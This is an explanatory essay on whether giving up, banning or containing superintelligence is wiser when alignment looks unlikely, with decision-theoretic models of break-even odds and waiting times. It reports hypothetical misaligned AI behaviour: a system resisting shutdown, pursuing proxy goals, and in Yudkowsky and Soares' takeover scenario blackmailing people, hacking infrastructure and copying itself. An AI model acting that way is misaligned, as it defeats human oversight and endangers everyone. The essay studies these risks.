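# When giving up or containing advanced AI is the better long-term choice, and how pessimism about alignment bears on it

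## What relinquishing and containing AI mean, and how the question arose

People relinquish a technology when they could build it but choose not to because they judge it too dangerous. They contain it when they allow some forms of it and forbid the rest. Since about 2000, some scientists and writers have proposed one or the other for artificial intelligence.

These proposals concern a civilisation that could build machines more capable than its own members. The machines might secure an enormous future for the civilisation or destroy it, and it thinks destruction is more likely. It can build them anyway, wait in the hope of better odds, or choose never to build them.

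Even if advanced AI would probably lead to disaster, giving it up may still not be the better choice. The good outcome may be worth so much that even a small chance of it outweighs a long and comfortable future without advanced AI. A civilisation without it would also still have to survive wars, plagues and asteroids, and others may build it even if the cautious do not. The choice therefore depends on how likely disaster is, whether time would improve the odds, how much a future without advanced AI would be worth, and whether a decision to give it up would hold.

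### The basic terms

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority today. Suppose a government can pay for either a hospital that will save ten thousand patients or a telescope that slightly lowers the chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity. A longtermist may well choose the telescope, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, and Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003) argues that there could be a great many of them.

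An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. An asteroid that kills everyone is a clear example. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would also count, even if billions of people lived under it. A war that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses nearly the same definition. A chess program already beats every human player, but it can do nothing else. A superintelligence would have a similar lead in physics, persuasion, military planning and the design of further AI. "Advanced AI" covers systems at or near that level.

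Alignment means shaping an AI system's goals and behaviour so that humanity keeps a good future when the system is more capable than people. For example, if health officials told a system to reduce the reported cases of a disease to zero, an aligned system would look for a cure. A misaligned one might end testing, which would also bring reported cases to zero, and might resist when the officials tried to switch it off. The officials would notice and correct the mistake if the system were weak, but they might not be able to if it were a superintelligence.

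### Four options

People who want less AI than the market would build favor at least four different policies, though they often sound as if they want the same thing. The policies differ most clearly in what would end each one.

Permanent relinquishment means never building superintelligence. Longtermists find this version the hardest to accept. Katja Grace's essay for the research group AI Impacts, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), lists objections she has heard to slowing AI down, including that people would have to forgo powerful AI forever and die when the sun swallows the Earth. This objection has force against a permanent ban but almost none against a fifty-year delay.

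An open-ended prohibition has no end date either, but its supporters intend governments to lift it once the world meets a stated condition. The leading proposal is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a nonprofit that worked on alignment for two decades. MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems drastically better, have good grounds for their confidence, and can keep the systems out of malicious or careless hands. It does not favour permanent relinquishment, and says it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. MIRI also acknowledges that regulators may struggle to tell when it is safe to go on, and if nobody can tell, the prohibition could become permanent by default. Nate Soares, then one of MIRI's leaders, proposed a way around this. Researchers would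 stop trying to build general AI from scratch and work instead on enhancing human intelligence or emulating human brains in computers, where success is easier to recognise and the risks are far lower.

Containment allows AI within limits on its generality, autonomy, power or spread. A government might permit one program that finds tumours in scans and another that translates contracts, while it forbids a single system that could do both and run the hospital as well. Such limits need no end. A person who believes that nobody will ever solve alignment can live with them indefinitely, since society still gets the tumour-finder. (Engineers also use "containment" for sealing a single system inside a secure computer. That is a technical precaution and a separate subject.)

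Under conditional restraint, developers slow down or stop at each stage until they can show that it is safe enough, while alignment research continues. Grace describes one form as halting categories of work until strong confidence in their safety is possible, and she notes that some systems might then never be built, if they are inherently unsafe. Unlike a prohibition, which blocks all development toward superintelligence at once, conditional restraint lets development continue as far as evidence of its safety allows.

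Which of these a pessimist should prefer depends on what the pessimism is about. Suppose two people both put the chance of successful alignment at 5 per cent if somebody built superintelligence this year. The first expects thirty years of research to raise it to 60 per cent, so she has strong reason to want a delay and also to want it to end. The second expects the chance to stay at 5 per cent for ever. Delay would give him only the extra years before superintelligence is built, so he has to choose between accepting those odds and permanently giving up the benefits of superintelligence. People in this debate have often confused pessimism about the present odds with pessimism about whether they will ever improve.

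### Joy's essay and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the word "relinquishment" into the discussion. He worried at first that small groups would be able to use the coming technologies, which would be small and portable. Nuclear weapons and similar twentieth-century technologies had been harder to obtain, he argued in *technology and humanity reach crossroads*, a talk he gave to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999, because they often required large installations, such as uranium-processing plants, or knowledge that few people had. He expected that by 2029 computers would be a million times more powerful than the personal computers of 1999, and thought that artificial intelligences exceeding our own might well follow within the century.

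In the talk, Joy named the dangers and asked for a discussion. He proposed a remedy in April 2000, in a much longer version that the magazine Wired printed as "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He asked technologists to give up research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms). Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that Joy thought these three fields could make humans an endangered species.

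The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped alert Joy to these dangers and often defended him against critics who thought them far-fetched, but he considered Joy's remedy too broad. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) asked at what level people should relinquish technology. They could give up all of it, as the terrorist Ted Kaczynski wanted, whole fields, as Joy wanted, or only particular dangerous things within a field. Kurzweil thought only the last option was workable.

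He argued that there is no central project to cancel, because nanotechnology grows out of a trend toward smaller parts throughout industry, and countless teams pursue it for their own purposes. He also thought the benefits and dangers come from the same knowledge, so a ban on bioengineered weapons broad enough to be safe would also deprive cancer patients of treatments. In his view, competition would ruin any company or country that abstained, and a broad ban would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the deadly skills.

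Kurzweil accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment. His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, against building anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. In a related design by Ralph Merkle, a tiny machine could copy itself only after fetching the instructions from a secure central server, so whoever ran the server could stop the copying. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, computer-assisted police surveillance and purpose-built defences.

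He offered the computer virus as evidence that such a mixture can work. It had appeared within a few decades and, by his estimate, did damage worth less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computing. He anticipated the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and argued that this strengthened his case because people would respond far more intensely to something deadly. His argument is reasonable for dangers that start small. Defences against viruses improved because the early ones did limited harm and programmers could study them afterwards. People could not respond in this way if the first serious failure of a superintelligence killed everyone.

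Max More, a philosopher of transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, was harsher. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, More (2000) called relinquishment "a utopian fantasy". He argued that the world had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, and he could not see how it would stop every company, government and hidden group from pursuing something less conspicuous. He added that coercion would only turn the fantasy into a dystopia.

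Applied to AI, Kurzweil's position is close to containment. As in his examples, fine-grained relinquishment works only if engineers can leave out the dangerous feature without losing what customers want. Most nanotechnology would still be useful without the ability to copy itself in the wild. In AI, the candidates for removal are generality and autonomy, which may be what customers want.

### The forum debate of 2021 and 2022

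Neither Joy nor Kurzweil made the argument depend on how hard alignment is. People began to do so two decades later on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. In late 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and had worked on alignment longer than almost anyone, wrote there that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that he saw no way out through hard work alone.

*What would we do if alignment were futile?*, a post its author no longer endorses, took Yudkowsky's view as given. It assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) would arrive soon, that alignment research would not be ready, and that the first AGI would therefore be misaligned. One of its two proposed responses was to increase alignment spending twentyfold, from a guessed $100 million a year to $2 billion. If the pace of progress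 grows with the square root of spending, a formula the author called a wild guess, progress would be about 4.5 times as fast, and five years would achieve what would otherwise take twenty-two.

The other response was delay. Several groups were close behind one another in the race, and a single deployment would be enough to cause catastrophe, so persuading only the leader would not be enough. The post listed measures ranging from talking to OpenAI, to export controls and influencing public opinion, to American sanctions and even war against those who broke the rules. Both responses assume that alignment can be solved with more work or more time. Despite its title, the post was about alignment being late, which "futile" overstates.

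One commenter, who took the stronger reading, wrote that if any AI would destroy the world, he would want states to dismantle every supercomputer, close the big chip factories and confiscate games consoles, but said governments would never agree to this. Another thought the pessimism was premature, because unsolved problems always look impossible and alignment might need only two more small insights.

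Discussion became more pessimistic on 1 April 2022, when Yudkowsky published "Death With Dignity", a post that was partly a joke but mostly serious. According to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he held that humanity was very likely doomed and should try to maximise the log odds of its survival. On that measure, raising the chance of survival from 0.1 to 1 per cent counts for about as much as raising it from 50 to 91 per cent, so small improvements to a terrible position are still worth a great deal of effort.

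A user called lc gave one answer that month in "What an Actually Pessimistic Containment Strategy Looks Like". "Containment" here means slowing AI development, as states try to slow a rival's nuclear programme. Israel, lc pointed out, does not rely on missile defence alone against Iran; it also tries to delay the Iranian bomb, and counts every year without one as a gain. lc argued that people who despaired of alignment were putting nearly all their effort into the equivalent of missile defence, and ought to be persuading researchers at the leading laboratories to stop. Commenters replied that the researchers most likely to listen were those who already cared about safety, so success would leave AI development to those who did not.

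*The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)*, from the same weeks, turned the complaint into a question about probability. It described a hypothetical expert who is 99 per cent sure that his own approach will fail but still advises everyone to keep working on it. The post argued that below some chance of success, other approaches deserve the effort. It named several, including international cooperation to build many narrow AI systems instead of one general system, which is containment in the sense given above.

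Yudkowsky had already challenged people who favoured policy solutions to first ban gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make germs more dangerous, and then AGI. The post objected that the easier ban might use up all the available time. A commenter defended the challenge, arguing that anyone who tried for the easier ban would run into most of the same obstacles. I think both were partly right, because they were answering different questions. The challenge is a reasonable way to test whether a ban on AGI is feasible, but trying for the bans in that order is a poor way to get one in time.

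In her December 2022 essay, Grace argued that her colleagues applied a double standard. They responded to the enormous difficulties of technical alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but treated the difficulties of slowing AI down as a reason to drop the subject. She thought "probably" was a better first guess than "of course not" about whether slowing down would work, though she did not claim to know.

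MIRI made policy its first priority in 2023, a position that Yudkowsky and Soares later defended in a book. It chose policy by comparing it with the alternatives, much as *The case for Doing Something Else* had recommended. MIRI had become less hopeful that a technical solution would come in time, while the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. It still thought policy was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely than any other plan it knew of.

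The choice is now discussed outside the forums. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, researchers at Anthropic, one of the companies building the most advanced systems, warned that rogue superintelligent AI could destroy humanity and put the odds in double digits. Axios added that the capabilities that make AI valuable also make advanced systems harder to contain, and that any move to slow American companies risks giving China an advantage.

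## How the choice depends on the chance of alignment

How much risk people should accept from superintelligence depends on what they would have without it, and simple algebra gives the maximum.

### The break-even chance

On a scale where immediate extinction has a value of 0 and a future with aligned superintelligence has a value of 1, let r be the value of a future without superintelligence and m the value of a future under misaligned AI. Both are averages over possible futures, weighted by their likelihood. For example, r includes the possibility that a world without superintelligence might flourish for a million years and the possibility that it might destroy itself in a nuclear war next century. The value m is 0 if misaligned AI would kill everyone and put nothing of value in their place, negative if it would keep people alive in misery, and positive if it would leave them a comfortable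 part of the world.

Let p be the chance that alignment succeeds. People who build superintelligence get 1 with probability p and m with probability 1 − p, so building is worth, on average,

p + (1 − p)m.

People who relinquish it get r. Relinquishing is better when r is greater than p + (1 − p)m. Subtracting m from both sides leaves r − m > p(1 − m). Dividing by 1 − m, which is positive because misaligned AI is worse than aligned AI, gives

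p < (r − m) / (1 − m).

The right-hand side is the break-even chance of alignment. Building has the higher expected value above that chance, and relinquishing does below it. The values in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Value without superintelligence (r) | Value under misaligned AI (m) | Break-even chance of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0 | 1% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 40% |
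| 0.5 | 0.3 | about 29% |
| any value no greater than m | at least r | none: relinquishing never wins |

Someone who puts the chance of alignment at 5 per cent should relinquish superintelligence if a future without it is half as good as the best one, but build it if that future is only a hundredth as good. This is awkward for longtermists who oppose building it. They usually care about extinction because the future could be enormous, but if only superintelligence can make it enormous, a future without it is worth a tiny fraction (r) of the best one, and relinquishment is better only if alignment is very unlikely. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches similar numbers from a quite different starting point. He compares the 40 years that people alive today have left without superintelligence to the 1,400 they could have with it, which puts the break-even chance at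 about 3 per cent.

The value of m also matters. In the third row, a future without superintelligence is worth only a tenth of the best one, yet the break-even chance is 40 per cent because failure would be considerably worse than extinction. In the fourth row, failure still leaves people a future of some value, so a lower chance of alignment is acceptable. If even a misaligned AI would leave a future as good as one without superintelligence, building it is at least as good as not building it, whatever the value of p.

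Even when alignment looks hopeless, relinquishment does not dominate building as long as alignment has any chance of succeeding. In decision theory, one option dominates another if it is at least as good however things turn out, and better in at least one case. If alignment succeeded, building would yield 1 and relinquishing only r. Relinquishment strictly dominates only if p is zero and r exceeds m. With p at one in a thousand, relinquishing may still be a much better bet, but people who choose it accept a small chance that they are giving up the best future available to them.

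All this assumes that a future twice as good in every measurable respect is worth twice as much. Economists usually assume that each further gain in consumption is worth less than the one before. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a number, θ, to represent how quickly extra consumption loses value. In one of its models, a planner with θ above 1 accepts very little existential risk, however much AI would speed up growth. If θ is 1 or less, the planner accepts far more risk, and the amount depends heavily on the increase in growth.

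To see why, suppose that m is 0, that people now consume ten times the amount that makes life barely worth living, and that aligned superintelligence would raise this to a million times. If value rises in proportion to consumption above the minimum, r is about 0.00001, and the break-even chance is roughly one in 100,000. At θ = 1, where value rises with the logarithm of consumption, the break-even chance is 17 per cent. At θ = 2 it is 90 per cent, because people already have nine-tenths of the value that consumption could ever give them. A utilitarian longtermist can resist this last result, because she expects the gain to come mostly from there being more people, and she counts the trillionth happy life as much as the first.

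### What a delay costs

The formula compares building now with never building. People could also build later, and for a longtermist a delay is astonishingly cheap.

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argues that standard utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development, not its pace, because an existential catastrophe would take away the whole future, while delay takes away only a small part of it. The loss from delay is still immense. Very advanced technology could sustain an immense population of happy people across the reachable universe, so an immense number of good lives go unlived in every year before it arrives.

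If the good future would last a billion years, with each year equally valuable, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total value. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point would gain a hundredth of the total, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. A thousand-year delay would therefore be worthwhile if it raised that chance by more than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

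This calculation leaves out the danger during the years of waiting. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses Bostrom's distinction between state risk and step risk. State risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, builds up for as long as a civilisation stays in a vulnerable condition. Step risk comes all at once, when someone takes a dangerous step such as launching the first superintelligence. Here, the yearly background risk is a state risk, and the transition risk is a step risk, which equals 1 − p if every failure of alignment is an existential catastrophe.

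McAleese compared them using rough guesses. He put the chance of existential catastrophe at 50 per cent if somebody had created superintelligence in 2022, and guessed that each year of alignment research would lower it by about one percentage point. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, he put the combined risk from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003 per cent a year, roughly 300 times smaller than that yearly reduction. McAleese thought that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. This conclusion would hold even if his guess about the yearly reduction were ten times too high, but not if research achieved nothing.

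Dangers from other new technologies limit how long it makes sense to delay AI. Ord estimates that engineered pandemics and other dangers humans might create, some not yet foreseen, carry a total risk of about 8 per cent this century, close to his 10 per cent for AI. An aligned superintelligence could help people survive these dangers, and they would lack that help while they waited. McAleese concluded that a delay of some years was probably wise, but that one of hundreds or thousands of years probably was not. He also pointed out that these dangers come from particular inventions, not from the passing of time. Waiting would therefore be safer if governments slowed the riskiest inventions along with AI and sped up the protective ones.

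### Binder's rule for when to stop waiting

Binder (2021) put this trade-off into a model that Bostrom describes as minimalist. In the model, people can launch a superintelligence whenever they like. An aligned one secures the good future, and a misaligned one destroys humanity. The only aim is to maximise the chance of reaching the good future.

Let δ be the background risk and S(t) the chance that civilisation survives for t years without superintelligence. Let p(t) be the chance that a system launched in year t is aligned. Civilisation has to survive until the launch, and then the launch has to succeed, so the chance of reaching the good future is

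S(t) × p(t).

Another year of waiting shrinks S by the fraction δ, the background risk, but raises p. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly proportional growth in p exceeds δ. Since S falls at the rate δS, the product Sp changes at the rate S(p′ − δp), where p′ is the yearly increase in p. This rate is positive while p′/p is greater than δ.

Because proportional growth in p is what matters, pessimism about the present odds makes waiting easier to justify. An increase of one percentage point raises p by a fifth if it starts at 5 per cent, but by only about a ninetieth if it starts at 90 per cent. If p is 10 per cent and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting a year lowers the chance of success by one hundredth of a percentage point. Someone who accepts those figures should wait if she expects a year of research to raise p by more than that.

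A standard case for the model has a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a transition risk that falls at a rate of 10 per cent a year. Since p rises by a tenth of the remaining transition risk each year, the two sides balance when

0.1 × (1 − p) / p = 0.001.

The transition risk is then just under 1 per cent. A risk that starts at 90 per cent takes about 45 years to fall that far. There is about a 4 per cent chance that something else ends civilisation in that time, but waiting still gives about a 95 per cent chance overall of reaching the good future, compared with 10 per cent for launching at once. The table shows other illustrative values for the two rates.

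| Background risk per year | Yearly rate at which transition risk falls | Transition risk at the best launch date | Wait, starting from 90% | Chance of reaching the good future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1% | 45 years | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 229 years | 72% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% | 23 years | 72% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 59 years | 28% |

The higher background risk might be the right figure to use for a government that fears annihilation by a rival and cares mainly about its own country. If safety improves at 10 per cent a year, that government would launch at a transition risk of 9 per cent, while someone who cared about all of humanity would wait until the risk fell to 1 per cent.

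The rule compares only this year with next year, so if progress comes in jumps, it can mislead anyone who doesn't also consider later years. Suppose p will stay at 5 per cent for fifty years and then jump to 60 per cent, perhaps because a generation of people with enhanced intelligence has solved the problem. The rule favours launching in the first year because p is not growing. Yet waiting for the jump gives a 57 per cent chance of the good future, even after fifty years of background risk at 0.1 per cent a year.

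AI that people have already built may also be dangerous while they wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) counts this danger against pausing. In Gan's model, a month's pause lowers the total danger if a month of research removes more future danger than running the current system for that month adds. The amount removed is all the danger still ahead multiplied by the fraction of it that a month of research removes.

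Gan illustrates this with a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The scenario covers the eighteen months from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses the top experts at virtually everything. If development continues at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. A one-month pause at the start, with research continuing at its usual level, would lower that chance to about 72 per cent. From about the sixteenth month, a pause would raise it, because the current system would already be very dangerous and little danger would remain for new knowledge to prevent. If safety research achieved nothing, a pause at any point would add risk.

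### Why a constant background risk favours launching eventually

At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a civilisation has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand, and no chance of lasting for ever. In Binder's model, never launching is therefore certain to end in failure, and a launch with even a one in a thousand chance of success is better. People should launch eventually, however bad the odds of alignment are, if p is above zero and the background risk never falls below some fixed positive level.

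They also shouldn't wait indefinitely, because even if research would one day make alignment certain, the chance of surviving to use it falls every year and eventually drops below the chance of success today. With p now at 10 per cent and a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, that happens after about 2,300 years. A longtermist who accepts the model can support a ban that lasts for centuries, but not a permanent one.

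One way out is for the background risk to fall fast enough. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) shows that a civilisation has some chance of surviving for ever only if its total risk, summed over all future years, is finite. A risk that starts at 0.1 per cent a year and halves every fifty years meets this condition, and leaves a 93 per cent chance of surviving for ever. A risk that keeps falling, but more slowly, may not be enough. If it starts at the same level and falls to a half of that after a hundred years, a third after two hundred, a quarter after three hundred, and so on, the total grows without limit, although so slowly that civilisation has a 40 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

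Trammell and Aschenbrenner use this condition to argue against technological stagnation. A civilisation that froze its technology at today's level would keep the dangers that technology has already created, and sooner or later one of them would destroy it. In their 2025 version, they add that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero. But a civilisation could give up superintelligence and still develop vaccines, better detection of new diseases and other technologies that make the world safer. In the 2024 paper, they note that delaying some technologies while encouraging others may reduce risk more than changing the speed of everything at once. They also point out that if each future experiment carries its own chance of catastrophe, speeding the experiments up only brings the danger forward, while never performing them avoids it. People who favour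 permanent relinquishment see superintelligence as an experiment of this kind.

However, safety alone is not enough to refute Binder's conclusion. In his model, success requires an aligned superintelligence, so a civilisation that lived safely without one forever would still count as a failure. Anyone who rejects his conclusion because a civilisation could stay safe without superintelligence must also hold that such a civilisation would have a good future.

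The other solution is to count the good in the years people live before the end, even if an end is certain. Let each year without superintelligence be worth u, on the scale where the whole aligned future is worth 1. The benefit of waiting is then u + p′, and the loss is still δp. If the background risk is constant, civilisation will last 1/δ years on average, so never building is worth u/δ in all, which equals r. When p does not change, waiting is better as long as u exceeds δp, or equivalently when p is below r. This is the original break-even rule with m set at 0.

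How much this helps depends on how much value one expects from success. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, civilisation can expect a thousand more years. If success would bring a billion equally good years, r is one in a million, and almost any chance of alignment is worth taking. If it would bring only two thousand, r is 0.5. A longtermist who hopes for an enormous future therefore gets little from this second way out and must rely mainly on the first. The years just ahead matter much more on a person-affecting view, which counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway.

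### Two kinds of pessimism

Together, the break-even chance and Binder's rule suggest a policy for each combination of present odds and trend.

| | The chance of alignment is rising | The chance of alignment is flat |
|---|---|---|
| High now | Wait while the gains exceed the background risk | Build now |
| Low now | Wait a long time, then build | Build now or never |

A long wait can be justified even when the chance of alignment is already high, if that chance is still rising. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a transition risk that starts at 10 per cent and falls at 10 per cent a year, the best launch date is 23 years away. Waiting until then raises the chance of a good future from 90 to about 97 per cent. If the chance of alignment is high but not rising, and is above the break-even chance, waiting has no benefit.

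When the chance of a good future is low but rising, a long delay can greatly improve it, as in the case where it rose from 10 to 95 per cent over 45 years. Many of the best-known pessimists seem to expect something like this. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence built today would almost certainly lead to doom, and they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom observes that they still appear to want humanity to build it after some very long delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race, but might not be enough. It calls on world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, which makes sense only if more time can help.

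A temporary delay is no use when the chance of alignment, p, is low and unchanging. If p, the background risk and the value of a year all stay constant, the case for or against waiting is the same every year. People should therefore build at once if p is above the break-even chance and never build if it is below. A twenty-year moratorium cannot be the best plan in either case, because people would lose twenty years of safety from other dangers if building is worthwhile, and would face the same bad gamble when the moratorium ends if it is not.

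Oddly, this implies that someone who has no hope that the odds of alignment will improve, and who thinks a future without superintelligence is worth almost nothing, should favour building it immediately, even if the chance of success is very low. To oppose building it, she would have to think either that the odds might improve or that a future without superintelligence is worth more.

Few people can claim to know whether the odds of alignment are rising, and Gan notes that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. But a pessimist who is unsure whether research would help still has a reason to wait. Suppose she thinks thirty years of research are equally likely to raise the chance of alignment from 5 to 60 per cent or to leave it at 5. Let r be 0.3 and m be 0. Building now is worth 0.05 and permanent relinquishment 0.3. Waiting thirty years, and then building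 only if the research has worked, is worth about 0.44 after allowing for a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. She does better to begin with a ban that governments can lift, even though she thinks there is an even chance that they should never lift it.

### The value of finding out first

Waiting can also be worthwhile if it doesn't make AI safer but shows people how safe it is. Suppose alignment is either fairly easy, with a 0.9 chance of success, or extremely hard, with a 0.02 chance, and the two are equally likely. Let r be 0.3 and m be 0 again. The average chance of success is 0.46, above the break-even chance of 0.3, so someone who had to decide today should build, with an expected value of 0.46.

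If she could find out which case is true before deciding, she would build in the easy case and relinquish in the hard one. Half the time she would get 0.9 and half the time 0.3, for an average of 0.60. The knowledge is worth 0.14, nearly a third of the value of building now, before subtracting any loss from the delay. That loss is small if delay adds only the background risk. At 0.1 per cent a year, the investigation would have to take more than about 370 years for building at once to be the better choice.

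The gain comes entirely from the chance that she will change her mind. If the chance of success were either 0.9 or 0.35, she would build in both cases, so finding out which was true would gain her nothing. It also matters that she can still build next year if she waits, but cannot undo the launch of a misaligned superintelligence.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test is right four times out of five, whether alignment is easy or hard. After a favourable result, the chance of success is 0.72, and she builds. After an unfavourable one, it is about 0.20, and she relinquishes. Her expected value is now 0.51, so most of the gain from a perfect test is lost. If the test were right less than about 68 per cent of the time, the chance of success would be above 0.3 even after an unfavourable result, so she would build whatever the result and the test would be useless.

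Whether it is worse to trust a bad alignment scheme or reject a good one depends on what people do after an unfavourable result. Worley (2019), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that trusting a scheme that will fail is astronomically worse than rejecting one that would have worked. He assumes that somebody will build AGI eventually, so rejecting a good scheme only causes some delay. If people gave up AGI permanently after an unfavourable result, rejecting a good scheme could be the worse mistake. In the example, relinquishing in the easy case loses 0.60 compared with building, while building in the hard case loses 0.28 compared with relinquishing. Worley's caution is much easier to defend if researchers keep working on alignment after rejecting a scheme than if they stop permanently.

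It is therefore a mistake to set a launch date in advance when the risk is uncertain and tests can reveal something about it. Bostrom recommends launching early if the system keeps passing tests and continuing the safety work if it keeps failing them. He adds that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

Standard real options theory, which deals with choices that people can postpone but not undo, predicts that investors will wait when uncertainty is great. Tan observes in *The Suicide Region* that the United States and China are instead speeding up their investment in AGI, while acknowledging that misalignment could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race in which each side tries to move before the other. A country in that race cannot keep the choice open by waiting, because its rival may launch first.

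## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present techniques and understanding would kill everyone, including its makers, and that governments should therefore ban it worldwide. A country that races its rivals to build superintelligence must believe that the winner could control it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody could.

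### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Yudkowsky and Soares begin by comparing the way developers make AI to growing a plant, which a gardener can do without understanding photosynthesis. An engineer who designs a bridge, by contrast, knows what each part is for. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), AI developers start with billions of random numbers called weights, which determine how a model turns an input into an output. An automated process nudges each weight up or down, depending on whether it made the right answer more likely, and repeats this billions of times until the outputs become intelligent. Biologists can link some genes to traits, but developers know even less about how weights produce behaviour, and they cannot give a model a goal by setting its weights by hand.

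Developers have to train an AI by rewarding what they can observe, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this will almost certainly produce goals nobody intended. Their main analogy is evolution. Early humans who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive, but evolution gave them a liking for sweetness rather than for energy itself. Once people could make their own food, they invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. An AI trained to win human approval might similarly come to want something that only coincided with approval during training. With more power, it might drug people to make them express happiness, or pursue something that has as little to do with human welfare as sucralose has with nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares think developers are very unlikely to hit on a goal that would keep people flourishing in all circumstances, because very few of the goals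 that training could produce would do so.

An AI could kill people without hating them. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. Humans clear the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, even though most humans wish orangutans well.

People would presumably fight back, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to lose. An AI could start by paying, persuading or blackmailing people over the internet, then break into the systems that run infrastructure, and eventually control machines of its own. They note that a language model with an account on X has already acquired more than $50 million in cryptocurrency, after asking its audience for money to hire a server. They do not claim to know how a superintelligence would win, but they compare it to the chess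 program Stockfish, which can be expected to beat a human player even though nobody can say which moves it will use. Stockfish can lose if it starts without its queen and rooks, though, and an AI would start with no body and little property, so the comparison depends on the AI gathering resources before people stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that even an AI about as clever as a human genius could do so, because it could copy itself almost instantly, think much faster than people and work without rest.

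Finally, they argue that humanity would get no second try, because if a misaligned superintelligence won, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Soares makes this point in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025). MIRI's researchers expect the hardest problems to appear only when AI is too capable for people to recover from a failure, so practice on weaker systems may not be enough. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes an earlier remark by Yudkowsky that he would feel "very relaxed" about alignment if humanity had 200 years and no penalty for failing. Yudkowsky's pessimism comes from the penalty and the lack of time, and he has never claimed to have proved that the problem is insoluble.

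A review in Lawfare objects that the book does not settle how hard alignment is, whether an AI takeover would succeed, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. The last question matters because a series of smaller disasters before then might provide the lessons that Yudkowsky and Soares think people will not get.

MIRI's leaders are also unusually certain of doom. According to *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, a forum post by an outsider, they put the chance at about 99 per cent, far higher than long-standing alignment researchers such as Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano do. The post attributes part of the gap to different views of how people will behave, as MIRI's leaders think rivalry and haste could lead developers to fail even if alignment turned out to be fairly easy.

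Suppose someone is 95 per cent sure of each of three claims: that the AI's goals will be wrong, that such an AI would win, and that there would be no second try. If each estimate assumes the earlier claims are true, she should put the probability of catastrophe by this route at about 86 per cent. To reach 99 per cent, she would have to be about 99.7 per cent sure of each claim.

### Why near-hopeless odds favour a ban

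If misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone and leave nothing of value, the break-even chance of alignment equals the value of a future without superintelligence, measured as a fraction of the value of the best future. With a 1 per cent chance of alignment, even permanently giving up superintelligence is the better choice if the future without it is worth a fiftieth of the best one. With a 14 per cent chance, the future without it would have to be worth more than about a seventh of the best one.

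The case for a ban that governments can lift requires even weaker assumptions, because such a ban may still lead to an aligned superintelligence. Suppose the years under the ban are worth almost nothing compared with the best future, and building now has a 1 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that civilisation has a 10 per cent chance of surviving the ban, solving alignment and then building safely. If the best future is worth 1, the ban is worth about 0.1 and building now is worth 0.01. A longtermist who thinks that only superintelligence can bring about a great future should therefore support the ban if she thinks humanity is more likely to succeed later than now.

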